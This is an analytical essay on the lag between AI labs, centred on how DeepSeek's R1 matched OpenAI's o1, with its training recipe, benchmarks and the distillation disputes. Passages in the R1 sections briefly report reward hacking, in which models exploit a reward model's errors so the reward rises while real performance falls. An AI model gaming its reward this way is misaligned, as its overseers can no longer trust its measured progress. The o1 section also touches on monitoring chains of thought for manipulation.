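Benchmark comparisons date a model from its release, which may be long after the lab had it. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days, or about seven months, before releasing it. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Followers also delay releases, so the actual lag between two labs is the public lag plus the leader's delay minus the follower's. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. If DeepSeek released V2 as soon as it was ready, the actual lag was about 21 months.

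Safety testing can lengthen the delay before a leading lab releases a model, and the lab may decide not to release it at all. Epoch AI lists this among the reasons its four-month estimate may be too low.

Compute also affects the lag. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, roughly seven times as many as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Part of DeepSeek's lag may therefore have come from waiting for chips rather than from the secrecy of OpenAI's techniques.

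Followers can also match a leader's score by a different method. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scores 147.4 on the index, and Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released 6.6 months later, scores 148.2. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about one eighty-sixth of the compute, so it can't have copied xAI's approach of training on an enormous scale. It may have had better techniques of its own or learned from other developers' models, but the scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Kimi K3 may be the reverse case, since scaling01 thinks it is considerably larger than Opus 4.8. If so, Moonshot may have matched some of Anthropic's results with size instead of technique.

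A follower can also have the technique before it has the capability. In January 2025, R1 was already a working reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, but it didn't match o1-preview on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose until May. The lag was 8.5 months for the capability but at most 4.3 months for the technique, and probably less, because DeepSeek must have had the method working before it released the model.

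## How o1's unpublished method was matched in four months

When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it disclosed the main idea behind the model and very little else. The accompanying post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), explained that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" had trained the model to use its chain of thought. It said that through this training the model had got better at noticing its mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones and dropping an approach that wasn't working.

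The post also had two graphs of scores on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. In one, accuracy rose smoothly with the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and in the other it rose with the compute the model used while answering. These graphs were probably more useful to rivals than any single score, because they suggested that the gain didn't depend on one clever trick and that applying more compute to the same method would increase it.

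OpenAI didn't say how it rewarded the model in training, which problems it used or how many, or whether the model searched among alternative solutions before answering. It also hid the chain of thought from users and showed them a summary instead, partly because it wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. It thought this would work only if it didn't train the reasoning to look acceptable. It also cited "competitive advantage". The few complete chains of thought that OpenAI published as examples were not enough to train a model on.

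Three members of the o1 team then gave a talk, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which OpenAI posted on 4 October. They discussed reinforcement learning, sub-steps and error correction, much as the announcement had. Three other members appeared on a podcast run by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, in an episode titled *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. The hosts presented o1 as a merger of language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players.

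Such hints gave people good reasons to guess the wrong method. AlphaGo relied on searching through possible moves. Brown was known for poker programs that also searched during play. Lightman was the lead author of a 2023 OpenAI paper on scoring each step of a model's reasoning. According to the announcement, o1 got its best AIME score (93%, against 74% for a single attempt) by generating a thousand answers and picking among them with "a learned scoring function".

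### What was already in print

Seven months before o1, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described most of the training algorithm that DeepSeek would later use for R1. For each practice problem, a small model of seven billion weights wrote 64 solutions, a reward model scored them, and training made the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. The small model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

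That is a modest gain. When the team let the model answer each question many times, they found that reinforcement learning had made right answers more common but hadn't raised the chance that at least one would be right. They took this to mean that training had made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve, without adding to its basic abilities. They suggested that tree search and better models for scoring individual steps might improve the model further. In their experiments, scoring each step had worked better than scoring only the final answer.

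DeepSeek had the algorithm in February 2024, but its researchers were looking in much the same direction as everyone else would be that autumn. They had also capped each solution at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which leaves a model little room to correct a mistake by starting again. For R1 they raised the cap to 32,768 and later to 65,536. OpenAI's second graph, which showed that longer thinking improves results, may have been the most useful part of the announcement for a team in this position.

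### The wrong guesses

Three ideas about how o1 worked were popular in the autumn of 2024. The first was tree search, in which a program has the model write several possible next steps, estimates which look promising, and expands those. The second was the process reward model, a separate model that scores each step of a solution instead of only the answer. The third was imitation. If o1's solutions were long and included frequent backtracking, training a model on similar solutions might be enough.

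A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried two of these within three months, reporting its progress as it went. In *O1 Replication Journey* (October 2024), the researchers used tree search to explore different ways of solving a problem. They then joined some of these attempts into one long solution that kept the wrong turns and ended with the right answer, and had GPT-4 fill in the passages where the writer realises a mistake. A model trained on only 327 such examples beat one trained on conventional worked solutions by more than 8% on MATH. The result was encouraging but still far from o1.

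By November the same team had found a shortcut. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) describes how they distilled o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had released alongside o1-preview. Since o1-mini hid its reasoning, they prompted it to expand its summaries into full solutions, and trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model with 72 billion weights on the results. The student beat o1-preview on the AIME. A review of these attempts from December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), points out that this doesn't mean the student had overtaken its teacher, because o1-mini also beats o1-preview on that exam. (DeepSeek's later tests put o1-mini at 63.6% on the 2024 AIME, and OpenAI gives 44.6% for o1-preview.)

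Distillation produced the capability but not the technique. A team that copies a model's solutions still doesn't know how to produce a better model, and it can't start until somebody else has released a reasoning model. The same objection applies to Open-o1, a public collection of long solutions that improved two small models on reasoning benchmarks. *Scaling of Search and Learning* notes that nobody outside the project knew the source of the solutions, and says they probably came from either human experts or a strong language model.

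Two other reports show how different the approaches were. *o1-Coder* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Beijing Jiaotong University, combined tree search with reinforcement learning for programming. The team first trained a model to write test cases so a program could check the answers. Correct solutions passed about 89% of the tests it wrote, but the first version of the report gave no score for a finished reasoning model. *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve* (Min and colleagues, 2024), from a group led by Renmin University of China, got further by imitation. After spending part of the autumn on tree search guided by a reward model, the group switched to training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,900 long solutions, mainly from two Chinese reasoning models whose chains of thought anyone could read. The trained model scored about 47% on the 2024 AIME, slightly better than o1-preview.

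DeepSeek reported that it also tried tree search and step-by-step scoring while developing R1 and gave up on both. Search didn't scale well because a solution in ordinary language isn't built from a fixed set of moves, as a game of Go is, and because it is hard to train a model to judge a half-finished argument.

An insider could have saved all of these teams time by telling them to reward the final answer and not bother with search or step scores. This assumes that OpenAI used neither method, which outsiders still don't know. But it is a good example of knowledge that is hard to acquire but very easy to pass on.

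### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, and a product, R1. Both began from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, and used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm from the 2024 paper.

GRPO works on one question at a time. The model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1's case, and each receives a reward r. The algorithm then gives every answer an advantage A, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

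A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

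If the model gets all four attempts at a question right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from that question. The practice problems therefore have to be ones the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and they have to get harder as it improves. The formula doesn't help a team find a hundred thousand such problems.

The full objective adds two brakes. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises the average, over the group, of

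min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − βD

Here clip(ρ) is ρ limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, making the right answer in the example more than 1.2 times as likely adds no further credit. Raising ρ to 1.5 would make ρA about 2.6, but the formula uses the smaller figure of about 2.1. This prevents one lucky group of answers from changing the model too much.

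DeepSeek almost completely removed both constraints. It set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, so an answer could become 11 times as likely before the limit applied. It also set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps. Guo and colleagues explain that a low ε cuts off learning for a significant number of tokens, while a high one can make training unstable. They credit Zhibin Gou with proposing the unusually large value. The 2024 paper included the formula but not this setting.

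GRPO was probably not essential. It simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs a second model about as large as the first to predict how well each answer will turn out. In a test on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but nearly as well after Guo and colleagues tuned one setting. GRPO mainly saved memory, compute and tuning, which would have mattered less to a lab with more chips.

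### R1-Zero

The rewards were simple. A program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran its code against a set of tests. The model also got a reward for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. DeepSeek didn't use reward models for reasoning problems, because its researchers had seen that with enough training, a model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In a later experiment with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests got worse.

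DeepSeek built R1-Zero without the usual first step of training on human-written examples. It gave the base model a template asking it to think before answering, then trained it with reinforcement learning alone. Over 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when it took the most common of 16 answers.

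The solutions also got longer, although no one had asked for longer ones. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and became frequent only after step 8,000, around the time the researchers doubled the maximum answer length. OpenAI had described o1 as learning the same habits. This is some evidence that the two companies used similar methods, but quite different kinds of reinforcement learning might also produce these habits.

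The run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. Together with R1's own training and data preparation, this came to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The figure leaves out the base model and the experiments that led to the recipe, some of which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips. The final runs took less than two weeks, so almost all of the four months between o1-preview and R1 must have gone on other things, such as finishing the base model and finding out what worked.

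### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed English and Chinese in the same solution and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

In the first stage, the researchers took correct solutions from R1-Zero and had people rewrite some of them in a more natural style. A language model then rewrote the rest, using those as examples. The researchers trained the base model on the resulting few thousand readable solutions.

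In stage 2, the model went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with the same kind of rewards as R1-Zero and an added reward for keeping its reasoning in a single language.

In stage 3, the researchers had this model solve many problems and kept only the correct, readable solutions, about 600,000 of them. They added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and trained on the whole set.

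In the fourth stage, DeepSeek ran a second round of reinforcement learning that mixed reasoning problems with general requests. Reward models scored the general answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps to limit the risk that the model would exploit them.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since R1 appeared, explains the order of the stages. Reasoning skills are fragile at first, so DeepSeek built them up with rewards that are hard to cheat and added the less reliable reward models only once the skills were secure. Readers still disagree about some details of the published recipe. According to the survey, stage 3 continued from the stage 2 model, but DeepSeek's own list of settings has it starting again from the base model.

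Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and Codeforces is a programming contest site that rates its competitors.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | IFEval (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 1,444 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 1,534 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 1,687 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 1,746 |
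| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 2,029 |

On the AIME, all four stages together gained less than two points over R1-Zero. They mainly improved usefulness and programming skill. R1-Zero would have been enough for a rival that wanted only to know whether reinforcement learning could produce o1's mathematical ability, but a rival that wanted a product needed the four stages, which involved many more small decisions.

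### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released to developers on 17 December 2024. It used OpenAI's published scores instead of running o1 itself, because access from mainland China was difficult. The table below adds the scores from the September announcement. GPQA Diamond and MMLU are tests of scientific and general knowledge, and all figures are percentages for a single attempt.

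| Benchmark | o1-preview | o1, September | o1, December | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| MMLU | 92.3 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 90.8 |

R1's lead in the first row, the most famous comparison, amounts to less than a tenth of a question on a 15-question exam. The two models also scored about the same on programming contests. R1 scored lower on a test of editing code in several languages (53.3% against 61.7%) and much lower on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts (30.1% against 47.0%). Models learn facts mostly in pretraining, so the SimpleQA gap probably reflects the base models rather than the reasoning technique.

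The lag depends on which version of o1 is used for comparison. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI announced o1 and 34 days after the version it matched. R1 was far ahead of o1-preview on the AIME, though not on SemiAnalysis's wider set of benchmarks. By the time R1 came out in January, OpenAI had already announced o3, on 20 December, and said it scored 96.7% on the AIME.

### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report, gives scores of 77.5% on the 2024 AIME and 96.2% on a 500-problem version of MATH, where R1 scored 97.3%. Moonshot did not release the model's weights. Unlike R1, Kimi k1.5 accepted images as well as text.

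Moonshot's recipe was very close to DeepSeek's. It also rewarded correct final answers and explicitly avoided tree search and step-by-step scoring. Its algorithm is derived differently but also compares each answer with the average of its group instead of training a second model to make predictions. Moonshot first trained its model on a set of long solutions, as DeepSeek did for R1 but not for R1-Zero.

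Moonshot's and DeepSeek's methods differ mostly in details that the GRPO formula leaves open. Moonshot estimated how hard each problem was by having an earlier version of the model answer it ten times and counting the successes. It also threw out multiple-choice questions and problems that the model could guess without reasoning, because a lucky guess would reward bad reasoning. DeepSeek got good results despite training on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Moonshot also penalized long answers, while DeepSeek let answers grow longer.

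Two companies published nearly the same recipe on the same day, so it can't have been very hard to find by then. The discoveries weren't entirely independent, though. Both teams had read the same papers and the same OpenAI post, and could study the reasoning models released in China since November. Their researchers may also have talked to each other.

### Who came next

The table gives each developer's first public reasoning model and the number of days since o1-preview. Some of these were previews or experimental versions.

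| Developer | Model | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| Moonshot | k0-math (mathematics only) | 16 November 2024 | 65 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| xAI | Grok 3 (with reasoning switched on) | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
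| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
| Mistral AI | Magistral | 10 June 2025 | 271 |

R1 was not DeepSeek's first reasoning model. DeepSeek said it had trained an earlier one, R1-Lite-Preview, with reinforcement learning, and reported that the model scored 52.5% on the 2024 AIME, ahead of o1-preview. DeepSeek had a working version of the technique within 69 days of OpenAI announcing o1. Training and testing the model took time, so DeepSeek must have started almost at once or already been working on the idea.

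Three of the first four followers were Chinese companies with less money and fewer advanced chips than Google, and they beat Anthropic and xAI by about three months. Money can't have been the main obstacle for the slower labs. If DeepSeek's figures are right, the reinforcement learning cost less than a senior researcher's salary.

DeepSeek did have a head start in this particular kind of training. At least eight of the eleven people who wrote *DeepSeekMath* were core contributors to R1, so by September 2024 they had been running and adjusting the algorithm for the better part of a year. They didn't need anyone to join from OpenAI in order to have experience. (Whether R1 also learned from OpenAI's outputs is a separate dispute.)

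The other labs may have had the technique for some time before releasing anything. xAI seems to have been waiting for its base model. Elon Musk said in early January 2025 that xAI had finished pretraining Grok 3, and the reasoning version came out about six weeks later. Anthropic built reasoning into its main product instead of releasing a separate model, and let users choose how long the model should think, which is more work than releasing a preview. A company with many paying customers also has more to lose from a model that rambles or switches languages, as R1-Zero did.

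Some labs may also not have seen how much the technique mattered. Before o1 came out, Anthropic already had its models write some of their thinking in a section hidden from users, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news item published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. This looks like o1's most visible feature, but as far as anyone outside knows, Anthropic hadn't used large-scale reinforcement learning to make the thinking good. Meta is harder to explain. It had more chips than almost anyone, and DeepSeek's full recipe had been public for over two months when Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but none of them was a reasoning model.

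This order of release counts against the view that hiring from OpenAI was the quickest way to learn how o1 worked. Anthropic and xAI recruit from the same pool as OpenAI, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, yet both released their reasoning models later than companies in Hangzhou and Beijing. If former colleagues had been the main source, Anthropic and xAI would probably have released first. But release dates are a poor guide to when each lab learned something, and an early tip could have been of little use to a lab without a suitable base model.

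### Whether it was the same technique

OpenAI has never published o1's method, so nobody outside the company can check how closely R1's method resembles it. The evidence that they are similar comes from OpenAI's announcement and from the models' behaviour and scores. Both companies used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought and found that their models learned to go back and correct themselves, and the two models reached nearly the same accuracy in mathematics.

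There are also signs that OpenAI had additional or different techniques. Its announcement described the training as "highly data-efficient" without explaining why. OpenAI also had a learned scoring function that raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 93% when the model could make a thousand attempts. DeepSeek avoided learned scoring for reasoning problems. OpenAI may have used its scoring function only to choose among finished answers, or it may also have used one in training and found a way to stop o1 from exploiting it.

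The best evidence comes from OpenAI. A week after R1's release, Mark Chen, who led research there, publicly congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He had little reason to flatter a competitor, though he may have wanted to point out that OpenAI got there first. Replication requires only an equivalent technique, and R1 qualifies. But Chen wrote "some" of the core ideas and didn't identify any others. If there were others, someone who had worked on o1 could still have told DeepSeek something useful in January 2025.

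## Where the followers' knowledge came from

R1 is a good case for testing the six routes, each of which would have left different traces. DeepSeek published an unusual amount about R1, and people with opposing interests have argued over where it came from.

If DeepSeek relied on publications, its methods should appear in earlier papers, which anyone can check. Independent discovery is harder to distinguish from inference from OpenAI's announcement, because the finished model would look the same, so the evidence has to come from the dates of DeepSeek's internal experiments. If the team was already training models to reason at length before 12 September 2024, it had found the idea itself, but if it started the week after, it probably got the idea from the announcement. Distillation leaves traces in the logs of the company whose model answered the questions and in the follower's training data.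 Hiring leaves employment records and often names on papers. Theft might show up as details in DeepSeek's code that match OpenAI's and are too specific to match by chance.

Outsiders can see the papers and the names, while OpenAI has the logs and DeepSeek has the training data and experiment records. Outsiders can also get evidence by repeating the work. If a third team gets the same result without using a particular route, DeepSeek didn't need that route, even if it used it. This is weak evidence of what DeepSeek actually did, but good evidence about the baseline lag, which depends on what a follower could have done.

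### Earlier papers and the o1 announcement

Much of R1 came from work that anyone could read. In 2017, OpenAI researchers published PPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek simplified to make GRPO. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference copy uses a formula that PPO's lead author, John Schulman, published in 2020. To generate practice answers, DeepSeek ran vLLM, a free program for running language models quickly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek "came up with new ideas and built them on top of other people's work", as Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports. Meta was giving away its models at the time, so LeCun had a reason to stress openness, but DeepSeek's citations support his claim.

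The main testimony for independent discovery is Mark Chen's remark that DeepSeek had independently found some of o1's core ideas. Chen knew how o1 worked, so he could judge from DeepSeek's paper whether the ideas matched, but he was in no better position than anyone else to know how DeepSeek came by them. He presumably meant that DeepSeek had worked out things OpenAI hadn't published, which could be true even if the DeepSeek team had read OpenAI's announcement the day it came out.

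The announcement revealed the main idea, but DeepSeek had to work out for itself that it should reward only the final answer, do without search, and loosen the limits on how fast the model could change. Those choices were most of what made the method work.

It is hard to say how much time the hint saved. DeepSeek's first results with the algorithm had been modest, so its researchers probably didn't expect what R1-Zero later showed. But the timing is consistent with the work starting either before or after the announcement. R1-Zero's main run took only about eight days, so a team with the algorithm ready could have started afterward and still released R1-Lite-Preview in November.

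Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must have already had most of the necessary knowledge, or learned more from someone than OpenAI had published in its post. Not knowing the technique would then explain little of Anthropic's 165-day wait before releasing a reasoning model.

### What distillation transfers

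Suppose a teacher model, partway through a solution, gives a 60% chance to "so" as the next word, 30% to "wait" and 10% to "but". In strict distillation, the student model receives all three probabilities, and training moves its own towards them. In loose distillation, it receives only the word the teacher wrote, perhaps "so". If the student had given that word a probability of q, training adjusts its weights to reduce −log q, which reaches zero only when q is 1. This one passage doesn't show that the teacher might easily have written "wait". Over thousands of similar passages, "wait" will appear about 30% of the time, so the student will learn roughly the same probabilities as in strict distillation, but it needs more text to do so. Companies that sell access to a model mostly return text, so a rival is usually limited to loose distillation.

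Distillation takes much less text than pretraining. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller open-weight models using about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. That is about 4.3 billion tokens, close to Epoch AI's estimate of around four billion. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Other teams have since built datasets of 17,000 to 894,000 examples from R1's outputs, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

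Epoch AI used DeepSeek's results to show how much of R1's ability students of different sizes retained. All of the students below are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and scores are percentages. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, so 37 billion is the figure to compare with the students' sizes.

| Model | Weights in use | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
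| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH, but on GPQA it kept almost none of the teacher's advantage over guessing, which would score 25% on the four-option science questions. Distillation seems to transfer methods for solving familiar kinds of problems more easily than knowledge, which a small model has less room to store.

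Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer get close to a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute. It doubts that this is enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute, and notes that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use. Nathan Lambert, a researcher Epoch AI cites, argues that a model that reasons well across many kinds of task still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

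A distiller gets some of the capability without the technique, as the Shanghai team that copied o1-mini did. But a rival model's outputs can also make the technique easier to carry out. Reinforcement learning needs many problems with checkable answers, and a strong model can write problems, solve them to produce an answer key, or grade attempts that a simple program can't. A follower that uses a rival's model this way still has to know what to do with the results, but it finishes the work faster.

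### Why hidden reasoning is hard to copy

*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, points out that DeepSeek shows R1's full chain of thought, while OpenAI does not do so for o1. This matters a lot to anyone who wants to train on the outputs.

One of DeepSeek's published training examples asks for the whole number n that makes the minimum of a certain sum a whole number. The reasoning section starts with a geometric picture, drops it for calculus, rechecks the steps after reaching a formula that looks too simple, and checks the final answer, 12. The solution that follows is a short, tidy derivation without the detours. Someone copying a model that hides its reasoning gets only something like this tidy version. A model trained on tidy solutions sees hardly any examples of recovering from a mistake, the habit that distinguishes reasoning models. The mathematics examples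 in DeepSeek's set average about 6,100 tokens, most of which are presumably reasoning of the kind that o1's users could not see.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully stop copying. The Shanghai team got good results by having o1-mini expand its summaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and Moonshot later trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. Reasoning that a model writes after the fact is probably tidier than the original, though, and leaves out many of the wrong turns. Final answers stay visible whatever the company hides, so copiers can still use them as an answer key.

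When DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview, the only other rival to o1, Moonshot's k0-math, had been out for four days. So apart from the few examples in OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek had almost no long reasoning from a finished reasoning model to copy.

### The accusations

In the last week of January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had proof of DeepSeek using its models for distillation. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of this but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). The congratulations from Chen, OpenAI's head of research, came in the same week. His statement and OpenAI's complaint could both be true, because a company can discover a technique itself and still train on a rival's outputs.

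OpenAI also raised the matter privately with officials soon after R1 came out, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2026). In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. In passages quoted by Reuters, in a report carried by Pakistan's The News, OpenAI said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. These passages describe what OpenAI observed but include no dates or logs that an outsider could check. DeepSeek didn't immediately reply to Reuters.

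The memo is mostly about what DeepSeek did after R1, with little about how the company learned to build a reasoning model in the autumn of 2024. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes a charge of distillation, though its title suggests theft of code or weights.

Anthropic followed with accusations on 23 February, counting more than 150,000 exchanges between Claude and DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million with Moonshot and more than 13 million with MiniMax. It said DeepSeek sought reasoning, answers on politically sensitive topics that would satisfy Chinese censors, and grading against set criteria, which would let Claude act as a reward model. Moonshot and MiniMax focused more on coding and using software tools. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's requests to particular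 DeepSeek researchers, and had caught MiniMax before it released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The three cases differ greatly in scale. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have drawn 100 billion tokens from Claude, based on a round ten million exchanges and Lambert's suggestion of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. Lambert thinks that much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to about 1.5 billion tokens, roughly a third of what DeepSeek used to distil R1, and some of those were for grading and censorship. Anthropic gave no dates for the DeepSeek exchanges and didn't mention R1. Although the accusation is good evidence that Chinese developers use distillation, it is weak evidence of how R1 was made.

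Both accusers want something from Washington. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese labs have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the export controls on chips, and distillation. It asks for tighter controls and a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal. In February, Anthropic had complained that people wrongly took rapid Chinese progress as proof that export controls were failing. That complaint would be weaker if DeepSeek had built R1 largely by its own efforts. Only Anthropic can see its own logs, so it may still be right, but it has a strong incentive to give a high estimate of how much Chinese progress came from distillation.

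Others have repeated the charge with more certainty than the evidence supports. In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had made R1 through a distillation attack, and added that its paper described using external data. The paper does describe outside material, such as programming problems from two contest sites, 5,151 from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. But these are problems, not answers from a rival model, and DeepSeek says its own models wrote the solutions.

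Some researchers look for signs of distillation by comparing the words and phrases a model uses unusually often with those of other models. Epoch AI says one such comparison could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, and FDD mentions developers who made the Gemini claim about the 2025 update to R1. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, partly because people have used similar evidence to suggest that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's models. A model can also pick up another's style from the web, where chatbot text is common. R1's style is a particularly poor guide, since DeepSeek seems to have shaped it deliberately. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, points out that DeepSeek probably filtered and corrected the training data to produce certain patterns, and DeepSeek has since confirmed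 that R1's lively first-person manner mostly reflects the company's own choices.

### DeepSeek's answer and the reviewers

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers had told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They did not publish the training data.

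According to the expanded paper, DeepSeek's own models wrote the reasoning examples used to train R1, and some of the examples of other tasks came from the data DeepSeek had used to turn V3 into an assistant.

Unlike the accusation, the denial covers only reasoning examples. It leaves open whether OpenAI's outputs were among the ordinary assistant data that DeepSeek reused from V3. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades developers on disclosure, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it also licenses proprietary data from outside companies, and a supplier could have used a rival's model to write some of that data. If either happened, it would have helped R1 with tone and everyday requests much more than with mathematics.

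R1-Zero is the best evidence against distillation as the source of R1's reasoning. DeepSeek trained it without any worked examples, and it nearly matched R1 on the AIME. If DeepSeek's account is true, copied reasoning can explain at most a small part of R1's score. An outside lab could test the account, because the base model and the algorithm are public and R1-Zero's run took about 101,000 chip-hours, or roughly $200,000 at DeepSeek's rental price. The lab would have to assemble its own practice problems, because DeepSeek hasn't released the ones it used.

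The weak point is the base model. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but it admits that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that this could matter because a model learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong, so the base model must already guess reasonably well.

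The size of this effect is easy to work out. If each guess has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of 16 guesses is right is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

V3-Base scored 15.6% on the AIME before reinforcement learning. With that chance of success on every attempt, it would find at least one right answer to about 93% of problems in 16 attempts at each. The share would be lower on a real exam, because a model usually solves some questions often and others never. A base model with a 1% chance would find a right answer to only about 15% of problems, and training would make little progress on the rest. If answers from OpenAI's models on the web had raised V3-Base from 1% to 15.6%, they would have been essential to R1, even though nobody at DeepSeek had set out to copy them.

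They probably contributed much less than that. V3-Base was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code written by people, and DeepSeek had other means of making a good base model, including trillions of tokens and a great deal of compute. The web also can't have held much of o1's reasoning, since OpenAI hid it and DeepSeek released V3 only three months after o1-preview. The chatbot output V3-Base could have learned from was mostly answers from older models such as GPT-4, which can't reason at length either.

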